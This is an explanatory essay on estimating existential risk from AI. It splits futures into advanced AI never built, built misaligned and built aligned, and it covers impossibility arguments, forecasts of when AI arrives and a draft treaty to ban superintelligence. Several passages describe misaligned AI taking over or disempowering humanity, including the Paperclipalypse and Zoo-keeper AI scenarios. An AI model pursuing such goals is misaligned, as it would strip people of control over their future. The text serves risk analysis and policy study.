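# Whether advanced AI is never built, built misaligned, or built aligned: the probabilities and what they mean for existential risk

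## The three scenarios and how they combine into one risk estimate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that developing AI leads to human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Published estimates of this risk are hard to compare because they often differ in the kind of AI they consider, the outcomes they count as catastrophes and the deadlines they use. Some also cover existential risk from all causes rather than from AI alone.

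The risk estimate considers three scenarios. In the first, nobody ever builds advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. In the second, people build it and it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. In the third, people build it and it is aligned, meaning its goals match what the people it answers to intend. Each scenario needs two estimates. The scenario probability is the chance that the scenario happens, and the conditional risk is the chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

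### Where the borders run

Every future falls into exactly one of these cases only once someone has fixed how capable an AI must be to count as advanced, and by what date. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median answer gave even odds by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median was more than 69 years later when the question was about "full automation of labor" instead. The dates are probably out of date by now, but the gap shows how much the threshold can matter. With a deadline of 2100, AI researchers' median answers would make "built" the likelier case under the first wording and "never built" the likelier case under the second.

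Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower threshold. It covers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. People could still do much of the thinking in a world with such systems, so that world could meet Carlsmith's threshold without meeting the definition above.

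In practice, "never built" means "not built by a chosen year", because a strict "never" would require a forecast covering the whole life of civilisation. Carlsmith chose 2070 because many readers can expect to live to see the claims tested. Suppose governments ban advanced AI in 2030 and somebody builds it after the ban ends in 2150. This future counts as never built if the deadline is 2100, but as built misaligned or built aligned if there is no deadline. Either classification works, provided that the estimate uses the same deadline for catastrophes as for building the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the chance of avoiding extinction over a fixed period differs from the chance of avoiding it in the longer run, and that neither is informative without its time span.

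"Misaligned" needs a threshold too. As Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, some writers apply the word to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour, and either way it is a matter of degree. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned strictly speaking but no cause for worry. The condition that the makers *would reject* the goals excludes such minor cases but leaves a grey zone. Lowering the threshold within that zone makes the misaligned case more likely but less dangerous. Thorstad uses this to object to the usual argument for AI risk, since evidence that some misalignment will occur is not evidence that AI systems will care so little about disempowering humanity that they go through with it.

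Some futures may contain several advanced AIs, only some of them misaligned. For Carlsmith, the danger is that humans are left out, whether by one system or by many in competition. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, notes that systems that respect human flourishing might build safeguards to protect people from those that do not. It seems better to classify these futures by the systems' goals at a fixed moment, according to whether aligned or misaligned systems hold the greater share of AI capability when AI first passes the threshold. If a future counted as misaligned only when humans lost, the conditional risk of the misaligned case would be pushed towards 1 by definition. Under the goal-based rule, the danger from a misaligned minority, or from a misaligned system built later, counts towards the conditional risk of the aligned case. The rule is somewhat arbitrary in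 borderline cases, but it gives each future one label.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "aligned" in a narrow technical sense, for an AI that tries to do what its designers or users want. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is therefore aligned, and what the tyrant then does to everyone else is one reason the aligned scenario still carries risk.

### Two other ways of dividing the futures

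*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts futures by how far AI advances and how people fare. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and the technology disappoints, much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI remains a tool and brings a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, largely for the good. In "AI-Dystopia", much the same technology entrenches surveillance and inequality. In "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", AIs improve themselves and no longer need people. The AIs in Singularia treat humans as benevolent gods would, while those in Paperclipalypse wipe humans out, from hostility or indifference.

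These worlds match the three cases only loosely. AI-Fizzle fits "never built", since LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* entry defines it as the futures in which transformative AI never appears. Aaronson and Barak leave open whether the cause would be technical or political. Paperclipalypse fits "built misaligned". In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI does "many" of the tasks of human experts, so those worlds have advanced AI only if "many" amounts to "nearly all". Singularia may not count as aligned, because its AIs could be kind by luck rather than by design. None of the worlds covers misaligned AI that takes control but lets people live.

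Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five worlds, and they allow that the future may mix them, move from one to another, or match none of them. Forecasters have assigned probabilities on Metaculus, in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which has a 2050 deadline. An undated reading put Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. These figures cannot be converted into probabilities for the three scenarios, because more than half of the probability falls on Futurama and AI-Dystopia, which are borderline cases of advanced AI being "built".

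*60+ Possible Futures*, an online list from 2023, divides the future much more finely. It has 73 entries, 22 without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI across the board) and 51 with it. It was meant to include any distinct future that its author subjectively judged at least 0.01% likely. The list groups the futures without AGI by cause: people prevent it, die out first, take a different path, or meet some stranger obstacle. It groups the futures with AGI by what happens to people, and these groups don't match a split between aligned and unaligned AGI. In "Bad human actor", the AGI is aligned, but the wrong person gets hold of it and everyone dies. In "Zoo-keeper AI", the AGI is unaligned but keeps a number of humans alive and fairly undisturbed, and the list classes this as survival with things "somewhat normal".

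The two entries are a good reason to treat an AI's goals separately from the fate of humanity. Another entry, "Once-but-never-again AI", shows how the threshold affects classification. In it, people build a powerful but not superintelligent system, suffer a catastrophe, switch the system off and never try again. The list puts this among the futures without AGI, but if the system could do nearly all human cognitive work, the entry belongs under "misaligned" or "aligned", depending on the system's goals.

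The initial division into scenarios need not involve alignment. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers five scenarios that differ in the speed of progress and in how concentrated development is. This division may well suit planning, but it is less helpful for estimating existential risk, because a fast or concentrated transition could end very well or very badly depending on what the AI is trying to do.

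### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe is a broader concept that depends more on value judgments. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any lasting, severe loss of its potential. Toby Ord's 2020 definition refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares the two definitions. Human extinction normally counts as an existential catastrophe, but only if we assume that nothing of comparable value would follow.

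Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows how that assumption can fail. If the beings that replaced *Homo sapiens* had the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter, the loss of the species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. In the "Descendant AI" entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, for example, human-like AIs gradually replace the original humanity, and most people feel good about it. This case may also involve disempowerment, since Bales observes that extinction would plausibly bring a loss of influence. It is extinction without disempowerment only if humans who keep control until the end and choose their successors have not lost control of their future.

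An example of disempowerment alone would be AI systems that permanently take over every important decision, against people's wishes, and then run a civilisation in which people and other beings flourish. Bales would call this disenfranchisement, the loss of human influence over the shape of civilisation. He distinguishes it from domination, in which AIs hold illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint even where people prosper, but they grant that this classification depends on a judgement about which forms of influence matter. Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise. This seems safer, because a reader can then accept the loss of control and still dispute the loss of value.

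An existential catastrophe can also happen without humans dying out or losing control to something else. Greaves gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come sooner. Greaves also includes a permanent totalitarian regime. This example is less clear because most people under the regime have lost all control, although in Bales's view humanity as a species is not disenfranchised while a human dictator makes the decisions.

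Surveys do not always make these distinctions. In 2023, AI researchers answered a question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), that combined "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into one outcome, so no one can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction.

### From three cases to one number

Write N for "never built", M for "built and misaligned", A for "built and aligned", and E for an existential catastrophe before the deadline. Because exactly one of N, M and A comes about, E can happen in three ways that never overlap: together with N, with M or with A. The chance of each combination is the chance of the case times the chance of E within it. Adding them up gives the law of total probability:

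P(E) = P(N) × P(E | N) + P(M) × P(E | M) + P(A) × P(E | A)

The vertical bar means "supposing that". The formula requires that the scenario probabilities add up to 1 and that E and the deadline mean the same thing in every term. The causes of catastrophe need not be independent of each other. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Case | Scenario probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
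|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Built and misaligned | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Built and aligned | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.245 |

Someone with these beliefs could correctly say that the "risk from AI" is 18%, meaning the misaligned case, and that total existential risk is 24.5%. The difference comes from catastrophes in the other two cases, some of which may still involve AI, for instance if the tyrant uses it. On the same beliefs, the risk is 90% if AI is misaligned, and about 24% if people build advanced AI at all (0.215 divided by 0.9). A headline writer could present any of these figures as "the risk of AI doom".

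Published estimates also differ in which risks they cover and over what period. Carlsmith first put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, and later at above 10%, counting only misaligned, power-seeking AI. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for total existential risk this century. Because the two estimates cover different risks, subtracting one from the other would be meaningless even if they covered the same period.

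The invented figures also show why it matters where the line between aligned and misaligned worlds is drawn. Suppose the aligned case includes some worlds with a dangerous misaligned minority, with a probability of 0.05 and a conditional risk of 0.3. Reclassifying those worlds as misaligned raises the misaligned case's probability to 0.25 and its contribution to 0.195, while its conditional risk falls to 0.78. The aligned case's contribution falls to 0.02, and the total is still 0.245. But if someone combines the new scenario probabilities with the conditional risks from the original table, the total comes to 0.2875, which is wrong under either classification.

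A more common mistake is to leave out a term. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes by whether an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilisation occurs. They warn that the branch without such a catastrophe, which includes a gradual loss of human control, can be dropped only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Similarly, leaving out the never-built case amounts to assuming that a world without advanced AI carries no existential risk.

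### A scale for the value of outcomes

The yes-or-no label "existential catastrophe" is too coarse for some comparisons. It covers both a future in which misaligned AI kills everyone and leaves the universe empty and one in which the AI kills everyone but goes on to build something of real worth. A numerical scale distinguishes the two. On this scale, 0 is a lifeless reachable universe, in which nobody ever lives anywhere that humanity or its successors could have reached, and 1 is the best feasible future. Futures below 0 are worse than a lifeless universe, for instance because their suffering outweighs anything good in them.

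*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go and uses gambles to define intermediate values. Adapted to this scale, a future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of a lifeless universe. Many moral views, including some non-consequentialist ones, can express their judgements this way, but not every reasonable view can.

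Their own gambles have near-term human extinction as the worst outcome, and *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) sets the value of existential catastrophe as a whole at roughly zero. Setting zero at a lifeless universe instead leaves open the value of a world that AI has inherited. The choice of zero has no deeper significance. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the difference between that future and immediate, painless extinction, so Greaves can speak of losing a fraction of it without any privileged zero.

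The scale also shows a problem with defining existential catastrophe as the loss of "most of the value" of the future. MacAskill puts the chance of survival this century above 80% but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Taken literally, the definition would then cover many futures in which nothing dramatic goes wrong. MacAskill avoids this by reserving the term for futures worth about zero. The alternative is to drop the label and replace the conditional risk in each term of the formula with the average value of that scenario. The sum is then an expected value, which is needed to compare building advanced AI with delaying it or never building it.

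## Never built because it proves impossible or civilisation fails first

Even without a ban, advanced AI might never be built, for one of three reasons. It might be impossible in principle for a machine to match human thinking. It might be possible but always too difficult or expensive. Or civilisation might collapse permanently, or humanity die out, before anyone builds it. The reason matters for the risk estimate because extinction before AI is itself an existential catastrophe, whereas people in a world where advanced AI is impossible still have a future to lose.

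### The argument that no mathematics can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, calls this perhaps the strongest case anyone has made against human-level AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks it into steps, which run roughly as follows:

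1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, let alone anything beyond it.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that a system must have to be "complex" in the technical sense used here. One is chaos, which means that tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. Another is a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. The system's parts, their roles and its boundary with the environment also keep changing, so past statistics are a poor guide to its future.

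Rapaport's main objection is to step 4. Landgrebe and Smith review the existing kinds of mathematical model and find that none can handle complex systems, but their conclusion requires that no *possible* mathematics could. Their example of such an impossibility is Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), but they offer no such proof of their own. They rely partly on eminent physicists' opinion that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. Simon also doubts step 4, citing NASA's recent missions as evidence that people can often find good enough approximations when they want them badly enough.

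Step 3 looks weaker still. Rapaport points out that a machine can compute the same function as a brain without going through the same internal steps. Simon makes a related point with hurricanes. Meteorologists may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Copying one person's brain would be like predicting that hurricane's arrival, and building *some* system with human-level intelligence would be more like modelling hurricanes in general.

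Landgrebe and Smith also make an argument that does not depend on copying brains. People cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, so a human-level AI would have to cope with them too, which would require adequate models of them. Simon replies that if coping means what people actually do about hurricanes and crashes, flawed approximations are enough, and computers already supply the best ones. If coping means doing better than that, people can't do it either.

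The book's claims about language are the easiest to check. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to reply appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. They expected failures such as missing a pun, or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. By the end of 2026, networks trained largely on text could hold long conversations on almost any subject and explain most puns, and their developers had built them without emulating a brain. These systems still make mistakes, as people do. Their success shows that a good deal of human cognitive work never required step 3, though it does not prove that AI will master the rest. The revised second edition nevertheless keeps the core argument unchanged, according to its abstract on PhilPeople.

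### The argument that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, in which case a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. Their claim is that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic budget could cover it.

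They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer must find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of human-like responses to it, and B is the set of all possible responses. The fraction is the chance of giving a human-like response by guessing at random. The margin ε(n) may shrink, but only slowly, as n, the length of the situation's description, increases. The requirements are deliberately weak, since the program only has to beat guessing by a little and the engineer only has to succeed some of the time.

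The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of inputs paired with yes-or-no outputs and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must tell which. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved this intractable, given the usual assumption in computer science that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently and contradict Hirahara's result, so under the same assumption no such method exists.

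Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the proof's assumption about data. The contradiction follows only if the learning method works on *any* data that a computer could efficiently generate, including data built to be unlearnable. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy then applies the same mathematics to ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour. The proof would make learning to classify those photographs intractable, although neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago, and would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

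To support the conclusion, a better proof would have to define the pattern of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others, because a method that fails on arbitrary data may work well on the data that people produce. One possible repair is to focus on cases where people carry out algorithms whose results are hard to learn from examples, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that we would learn little about intelligence from a machine's failure to guess the output without the key. He claims only that this theorem leaves open whether human-level AI is achievable.

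Evidence from 2026 counts against van Rooij and colleagues' further claims that existing systems fail even the low standard in their theorem and that better performance cannot scale up. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the record at 1.5 hours on April 20 and at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, after METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By the end of the year, the best models often finished jobs that take a programmer a day or longer, and random guessing would almost never produce a working program of that size.

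Intractability concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, so success at any fixed size cannot refute the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem cannot rule out success at the fixed size of the problems people actually face. Advanced AI, as defined here, also has to do people's work at least as well as they do, but does not have to respond as a person would.

### Practical limits and collapse

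The more ordinary obstacles to advanced AI are material. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group called the AI Futures Project, allows for computing power to grow more slowly as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adds that training data may run short. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks current methods may be weak at learning continuously and from few examples.

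Any of these could delay advanced AI by decades, but it is harder to see how they would prevent it for ever. Even if the supply of chips stopped growing, developers could keep using existing ones and looking for more efficient methods. For advanced AI never to be built, every later generation would also have to fail or stop trying.

Civilisational collapse could prevent advanced AI by ending attempts to build it, but only if the collapse is permanent, since a society that rebuilds can try again. The chance that permanent collapse comes first depends on how long AI takes. If the risk were 0.1% a year from 2027, to take an illustrative figure, the chance would be about 2% for AI that would otherwise arrive in 2050 and more than 15% for AI that would otherwise arrive in 2195. People who expect advanced AI soon should therefore give this outcome little weight, even if they are pessimistic about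 nuclear war or pandemics.

Collapse can still account for most of the conditional risk in the never-built case. The invented table in the previous section gave that case a probability of 0.1 and a conditional risk of 0.3. Those figures could arise if collapse or extinction comes first with probability 0.02, and the other 0.08 covers worlds that simply never build AI and have a 12.5% risk of a later catastrophe. The two parts add 0.02 and 0.01 to the overall risk, and dividing the total of 0.03 by 0.1 gives 0.3. Someone who becomes convinced that advanced AI is impossible should raise the probability of "never built" but lower its conditional risk, because worlds that survive would then make up more of the case.

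### Why "not by 2070" is not "never"

The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summed up Landgrebe and Smith's view as "not by 2025, not ever!" in response to Elon Musk's 2020 remark that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. But a missed deadline is only weak evidence that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

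A forecast of when AI will arrive can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each year, the chance that somebody has built it by then. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. If p is the chance that anyone ever builds advanced AI, and G(t) is the chance that it arrives by year t *supposing that it arrives at all*, the height of the curve is

F(t) = p × G(t)

As t increases, G(t) approaches 1 and the curve levels off at p. The gap between that level and 100% is the probability that AI is never built. At any earlier date, the gap between the curve and 100% also includes the chance that AI is built later.

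In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

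Multiplying the experts' dates by 80% gives the first three rows below. These are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The rows after 2100 are invented to show two ways the curve might continue.

| By | If the curve levels off at 90% | If it approaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2200 | 88% | 92% |
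| 2500 | 90% | 99% |
| No deadline | 90% | 100% |

The two columns are identical up to 2100, but one gives "never" a probability of 10% and the other gives it zero. A straight line between the points for 2065 and 2100 gives about a 63% chance that advanced AI is built by 2070, which leaves about 37% for "not by 2070". "Never" can have at most 20%, and that includes not only impossibility but also bans, collapse, AI that arrives after 2100 and AI that is too expensive to meet the definition.

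Few surveys have asked about "never" directly. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and conference participants for the years by which machines able to do most human professions would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Of 170 people, 2 ticked it for 10%, 7 for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Those who ticked it for 90% saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would never exist, which does not mean they thought them impossible. Only the 7 who ticked it for 50% thought "never" the likelier outcome. Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers leave out collapse. The answers predate most of the progress in deep learning and are now mainly of historical interest.

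The same reasoning helps with forecasts with very long tails. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. Their January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence were much more spread out, with 10th to 90th percentile ranges of 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's range leaves a 10% chance that superintelligence is built after 2195 or never, so the chance of never is at most 10%. Both say that superintelligence will eventually be built, which suggests that they attribute most of the tail to delay.

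Forecasters can also quickly change the probability they give to late arrival. In 2021 Lifland gave roughly a one-in-three chance that transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, would not arrive this century. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project specified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore exclude government slowdowns, so the probability they leave for very late dates cannot be used as an estimate of the total chance that advanced AI is never built.

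### Moving the threshold to superintelligence

Raising the threshold can only increase the probability of "never", because any world that never gets human-level AI never gets superintelligence either. The increase depends on how likely AI is to stall in between:

P(no superintelligence) = P(no human-level AI) + P(human-level AI) × P(stall | human-level AI)

If the chance that AI never reaches human level is 5%, and the chance that it permanently stalls after reaching human level is 10%, the chance that it never reaches superintelligence is 14.5%. With a 30% chance of a stall, that rises to 33.5%. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that human-level AI is coming and still seriously doubt that superintelligence is.

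Under the AI Futures Project's demanding definition, a superintelligence's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some runs of the project's model, progress stalls before that point and resumes only with more computing power. Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. The other 40% includes slower progress as well as a permanent stall, so it is not an estimate of the chance that superintelligence is never built. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2085 for the automated coder and 80 years later for superintelligence.

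A world where AI stalls at human level still counts as "built" in the three scenarios. Using the probability of never reaching superintelligence for the never-built case would therefore overestimate that case's probability and leave out whatever danger human-level AI poses.

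## Never built because it is forbidden

Governments could also prevent advanced AI by forbidding it. A global prohibition is an effective worldwide ban on building advanced AI. It may be a pause of months or a few years, a ban of decades, or a permanent ban.

Unless the estimate has a deadline, only a permanent ban means advanced AI is never built. After a pause or a long but temporary ban, people still build it, and it may be more likely to be aligned because researchers have had more time to work on alignment. Whether a delay would do more good than harm and whether a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe are separate questions.

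Most proposals are for temporary bans. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to pause for at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to show what such a ban might look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their treaty has no expiry date, but they intend it to be temporary, ending once alignment researchers have a record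 of solving alignment problems and governments can control misuse, which might take decades.

A ban's threshold matters as much as its duration, since a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow human-level AI. The MIRI draft is named after superintelligence, but it is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. Advanced AI could do that research, so the halt would also prevent advanced AI.

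### How the draft treaty would work

A lasting ban needs the agreement of every state able to build advanced AI, or a way to stop those that refuse. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore creates a coalition that aims to include every country, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff.

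The central rule limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
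| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would immediately rule out training runs as large as some already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is over the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training the model.

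To enforce the limits, each state would have to find its AI chips and move large clusters into monitored facilities within 120 days. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

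Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the work the owner declared. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are enough to run an existing model but not to train a large new one. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

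Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. It allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 research staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced models.

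The draft allows inspections of suspected violations at 24 hours' notice. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's intelligence services and by offering whistleblowers asylum. If a country persists, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its AI projects by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

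A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or destroy its large chip clusters. It can still face attack afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence.

### Why a ban might hold

The best reason for optimism is that advanced AI currently depends on hardware that is hard to make and hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues admit that their own threshold of 16 H100s would be hard to enforce.

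Governments also have experience with most of the methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 members. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it widely. These cases show that states will accept intrusive inspections and give up some weapons, though none of them had to prevent every violation.

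*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first describes the race as its supporters see it, as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this gets the payoffs wrong. Racing makes takeover by misaligned AI and preventive war more likely, and the winner suffers from these too. Winning may also fail to bring the total dominance that racers hope for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is now the better choice when

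3q > 2.5q + 1 × (1 − q)

which means when q is greater than two-thirds. On these numbers, a ban can serve both countries' interests, and the job of inspections is to keep each side confident enough that the other is complying. But the payoffs only change in this way if leaders believe in the dangers, and Scher and colleagues thought that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

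### Why a ban might break down

The hardware argument weakens as training requires less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would fall about 59,000-fold, and 16 chips could do what had taken about 945,000. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough.

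The limits on research are meant to prevent this, but they would have to work extremely well. If they slowed progress tenfold, the same 59,000-fold fall would take a century, which would help a 30-year ban far more than a permanent one. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of normal progress. A small group working on a very different approach with ordinary computers would be even harder to detect.

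The coalition could respond by lowering its thresholds, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on AI training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak was answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The objection seems exaggerated for a ban that starts with clusters worth $500,000, which very few individuals own. It grows more serious the longer the ban lasts, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable.

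AI progress since 2025 has also made the draft harder to apply. The draft concentrates on stopping people from training dangerous models, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do this, governments must also control their use, which requires more invasive monitoring. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A ban agreed now might therefore have to restrict the use of existing models, some of which people can already download and run privately.

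A government that expects AI to give it decisive military superiority also has a reason to cheat on a ban, and its rivals have a reason to suspect it of cheating. The threat of force may do little to deter the strongest states, because bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The draft's precedents for military action are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

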